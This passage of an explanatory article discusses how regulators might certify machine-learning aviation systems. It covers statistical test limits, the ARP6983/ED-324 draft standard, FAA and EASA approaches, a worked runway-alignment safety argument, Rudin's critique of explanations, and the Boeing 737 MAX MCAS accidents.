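If they recognise half the faults, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the explanation method cannot reveal a fault, d is zero and no number of inspections helps. The hidden term that commanded full deflection above 14 degrees was such a fault, because the SHAP data never reached that angle. The sample must also represent real operations. Ten thousand decisions from one calm flight are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer independent trials.

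Functions that are less critical and rarely used need fewer test cases. Suppose an airliner needs diversion advice once in 1,000 flight hours, and bad advice is a "major" failure, which the FAA allows about once in 100,000 hours. The adviser may then fail once in every 100 uses, and 300 representative cases without a failure would be enough to show this. A developer could get that evidence by checking the advice directly. Explanations would improve that evidence only if they helped the checkers recognise bad advice, and the experiments with pilots give little reason to assume they would.

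Regulators accept the chain from requirements to code and tests as evidence for conventional level A software, because nobody could fly it for the 3 billion hours needed to prove it statistically. This practice is the best argument for explanations, since understanding how a system works can justify conclusions about untested cases. But explanations of sampled decisions do not establish that the understanding holds for those cases.

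### The draft standard and the FAA's alternative

The American and European authorities are looking for their own substitute. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes Europe's approach as standards first and America's as applications first. The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to connect the two approaches.

The draft standard adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers treat one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". They write requirements for it, control the quality of its data, train its models and verify them against the requirements. They must also check that the models still perform correctly on the aircraft's computer, since a network trained on powerful machines may behave slightly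 differently there.

The committee's earlier statement of concerns included explainability, because designers and users may find a model's behaviour hard to interpret or justify. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft's approach to safety in August 2025, they listed hazard assessment, system requirements, performance thresholds and restrictions on training, but not explanations. According to their slides, a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified.

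The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The working group's EUROCAE page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the next meeting for 7 December, just over three weeks before the target publication date. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has set out six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence:

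| Characteristic | A possible question about a runway-vision network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its estimates match the correct positions in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside and outside its design domain? |
| Expected error | How large an error should engineers expect on new images? |
| Level of confidence | How sure are they, statistically, of its estimates? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the estimate move when the image changes slightly? |
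| Data completeness | Do the data cover the full range of valid images? |

Sensitivity is closely related to what a gradient map shows. A developer could turn the same calculation into usable evidence by setting a limit, for example that a 1 per cent change in brightness must not move the position estimate by more than 10 centimetres. The developer would then report whether the network stayed within the limit and over which images, without needing to produce a map.

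In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA mentions explainability once, in a list of research topics. It relies mainly on testing, experience with less critical systems, and criteria agreed for each project. It also avoids mentioning trust in AI and keeps responsibility with the designer. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that certification under the roadmap will require AI decisions to be traceable and either understood or overseen by people. However, the principle they are summarising is about treating AI as a tool and making clear who is responsible, and it does not include that requirement.

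The FAA expected that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It planned to publish position papers on specific uses in early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. Its research topics include run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches to a backup system if the learned component misbehaves. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assessed this approach in June 2026 and recommended further research on real-time monitoring. The FAA asks why a system would not use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. One answer is that the backup may be safe but perform badly, for example by abandoning a landing whenever the camera image is slightly unclear.

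### A worked safety argument

The FAA and NASA are also exploring three "overarching properties" as an alternative route to approval. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the system beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. The FAA regards innocuity as the hardest of these for AI.

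*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical level A system. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy. After touchdown, three cameras feed three neural networks, which estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the two. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft.

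The researchers started with the hazard of incorrect steering, which could be catastrophic. They traced it to misleading estimates, and then to possible causes in the network, such as image noise missing from the training data. They then required the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output. Since no one can train for every image, they added a requirement outside the network that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

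This argument links a hazard to requirements and shows where evidence is needed, but much of that evidence does not exist yet. The network learned from 179,327 simulated images of one runway, and its average squared error was more than four times as high at night as in the afternoon. The test set had 26,396 images. Even if these were independent and the network had made no dangerous errors on them, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous errors would be about 1 in 9,000 images. The images were not independent, because the simulated camera took one every second as the aircraft moved.

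Having three networks helps less than it seems to. If each fails dangerously in 1 landing in 1,000, independently of the others, all three fail together in 1 landing in a billion. But suppose that one in every hundred of each network's failures has a cause that makes all three fail, such as faded paint. They then fail together in about 1 landing in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. They might also all give the same wrong position, in which case the disagreement alarm would not sound.

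Paul and colleagues require developers to identify the network's failures and counter each one, either in the network's own requirements or in those of the systems that use its output. This avoids the need to understand the network's internal parts. They leave open whether the argument could include some explanation of the design. They also don't know how to assign failure probabilities to a network as engineers do for sensors, a gap that is more serious at level A.

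### MLEAP and Europe's search for measurable evidence

European regulators give explanations a larger formal role, but explainability was not one of the three topics of EASA's main research on approving machine learning. EASA set up the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to support approval of learned systems across all the areas of aviation it regulates. The project studied whether models generalise to new data, whether data are complete and representative, and whether models are robust to disturbances.

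EASA wants a measurable limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than in testing. For a frozen network and n independent test cases that played no part in its training, a standard statistical result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives, with 95 per cent confidence:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(3 / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A network that failed 1 per cent of its tests could therefore have a true error rate of up to 2.2 per cent. That rate is far too high for a critical function, but it is a definite figure with stated assumptions. The most doubtful of these is that the test cases resemble real flights, so MLEAP's work on representative data matters as much as the formula.

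EASA's conference paper also includes questions that authorities could ask applicants. The safety questions are whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and how it connects to the safety assessment. Explanations appear under the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. This is sensible for explanations to pilots, which are meant to help them act. EASA still requires explanations for engineers and certifiers, but only as a supplement to learning assurance.

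### Has a regulator approved a learned function?

The first European approvals have taken longer than the industry expected. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean hoped to certify a camera system that detects other aircraft by early 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway-overrun alerting to come first and traffic detection next, within 12 months. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

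In July 2026, EASA certified a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners, but this does not appear to be the AI milestone that Dubois described. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers to "predictive algorithms" and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system energy-based, but neither mentions a trained model. Engineers can predict landing distance from speed, mass and braking without machine learning.

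Daedalean's traffic detector has no announced approval. In an interview at the 2025 Paris Airshow, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Agreement on a method removes a major obstacle, but the detector still has to pass certification.

The clearest American example is at the same stage. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose a level D function, for which an error has only minor consequences. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, details of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then accepted a way to demonstrate compliance, which the two set out in an approved issue paper, the FAA's way of settling new questions on a single project. Bezzecchi and colleagues,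 one of whom works at Collins, say this shows that machine learning can be certified under existing processes, but they do not report that the finished product has been approved. They also do not list explanations among the evidence Collins supplied.

The FAA describes the risk models in the ACAS X collision-avoidance standards as products of machine learning, which makes ACAS X an earlier example of machine learning in aviation by some definitions. But ACAS X uses tables of calculated scores, so it is not a precedent for approving a trained neural network.

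### Readable models or explained ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the use of explained black boxes for important decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the network, people could use it instead of the network. Rudin also shows that a saliency map explaining why an image is a husky can look almost the same as one explaining why the same image is a flute. Such a map may show which parts of the image affected the network's output, but not how the network used them.

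Rudin also argues that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past offences. Developers should therefore not use a black box for an important decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. The argument is strong when applied to functions with a few physical inputs, so a developer who wants a learned elevator controller should first have to show that a gain schedule cannot do the job.

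Rudin's argument is weaker for other aviation tasks. No one has a short, readable rule that finds a runway among 200,000 pixels. Even with few inputs, a readable model can perform worse, as the decision trees did on the simulated moon landing. Explanations can also be exact over a limited range, as van Zijl's linear laws were for each frozen network. In those cases, Rudin's argument supports van Zijl's idea of building conventional controllers from the linear laws, though these would be less adaptable.

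Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, instead propose explanation as a pathway to certification. They want to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", because good test results reveal little about why a model works or where it will fail. In their three-part framework, engineers would compare explanations with known physics, watch how explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

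The first part could catch a controller that responds to an input it should ignore, but it needs care because the Delft studies showed that the sign of an attribution can depend on how engineers describe the inputs. The same elevator controller could therefore pass a physics check written for one set of inputs and fail one written for another. The other two parts are easier to measure. The detector that used SHAP values to spot attacks on drones worked on a similar principle, but was far less reliable than a critical function needs.

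Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need rigorous validation. Their comparison of explanation to structural inspection suggests how to validate explanations. Before engineers rely on a method for finding cracks in metal, they measure how often it finds cracks of a given size. A common standard is 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. Finding 29 cracks out of 29 meets this standard, because a method that detects only 90 per cent of cracks would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

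Researchers could test explanations in the same way. They could train 29 networks with a planted fault, such as dependence on a hangar, mix them with sound networks, and see whether inspectors find every fault without rejecting too many sound networks. The result would apply only to that kind of fault, just as a test on surface cracks reveals little about deep ones. But it would measure d, the detection probability, which is needed to interpret an inspection that finds no fault.

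Others would rely on performance. The draft standard's committee treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds", and the FAA foresees an industry standard for validating some models as black boxes. This is reasonable for an altitude adviser at level D. Supporters can also point out that regulators license pilots through exams and check flights without inspecting their brains. The comparison is limited because examiners know a great deal about how people fail, and the FAA warns that AI malfunctions differently. At level A, the 3 billion hours rule out relying on tests alone. Developers would also need proofs, restrictions on what the network can command, or a trusted backup.

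### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that engineers can understand can also be dangerous. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It used no machine learning, and an engineer could explain its logic in a sentence.

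MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots repeatedly pulled it back up, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

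The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was unsafe and was based on a poor hazard assessment. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested such movements in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, FAA rules would not have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it.

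Readable code also didn't lead Boeing to disclose how MCAS worked, and a regulator can't assess even simple logic if a company conceals it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. During development, it had extended the system to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser much further. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change.

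The MCAS case suggests that an interpretable model is not enough, but it does not support using opaque ones. The fault in MCAS was easy to diagnose and correct once investigators knew what to look for. Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event and limits how far the system can move the stabiliser. Finding and correcting an equivalent fault in a neural network could take much longer.

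An explanation in the cockpit might also have helped. A faithful message would have given high angle of attack as the reason for the movement, because the software's input showed a high angle even though the aircraft's actual angle was not high. A crew who saw that message beside the two sensor readings would have had a better chance of finding the fault, though Boeing would have had to tell pilots that MCAS existed.

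### Where explanations can help

Explanations are most useful when they lead to other kinds of evidence. If a saliency map highlights a hangar, the developer can add "runway without a hangar" to the hazard assessment as a possible cause of misleading guidance. The developer can then write a requirement, collect images without hangars and measure the error. The certifier would rely on the measurement rather than the map. For a system with three networks, engineers could also use explanations to check whether all three depend on the same feature, such as a painted line.

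An explanation can make testing much more efficient if it points to the conditions in which a fault appears. Suppose a fault appears in 1 approach in 100,000 overall, but in 1 in 20 where there is no hangar and the sun is low. Random testing would need about 300,000 approaches for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If an explanation pointed to the right conditions, 59 approaches in those conditions would give the same chance. The developer would still need a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, because those 59 approaches are deliberately unrepresentative.

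Debugging needs a similar separation. Paul and colleagues require developers to keep the data for building a network apart from the data for its final assessment. If engineers study explanations of failures in the final test set and then retrain the network to remove those failures, they have used that set for development and need new data to assess the corrected version. The FAA also requires fresh assurance for each new version, since a change that removes the dependence on hangars could introduce another fault.

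Explanation methods may be most useful in accident investigation, because investigators need to explain only one event, not the network's behavior across the whole design domain. With the recorded inputs and the exact weights, they can reproduce the network's command and use attributions to decide which inputs to examine. They can then replace a suspect sensor reading with the correct one and run the network again. If the dangerous command disappears, they have strong evidence that the reading caused it, and the manufacturer can add this failure to the hazard assessment and test for it across the fleet.
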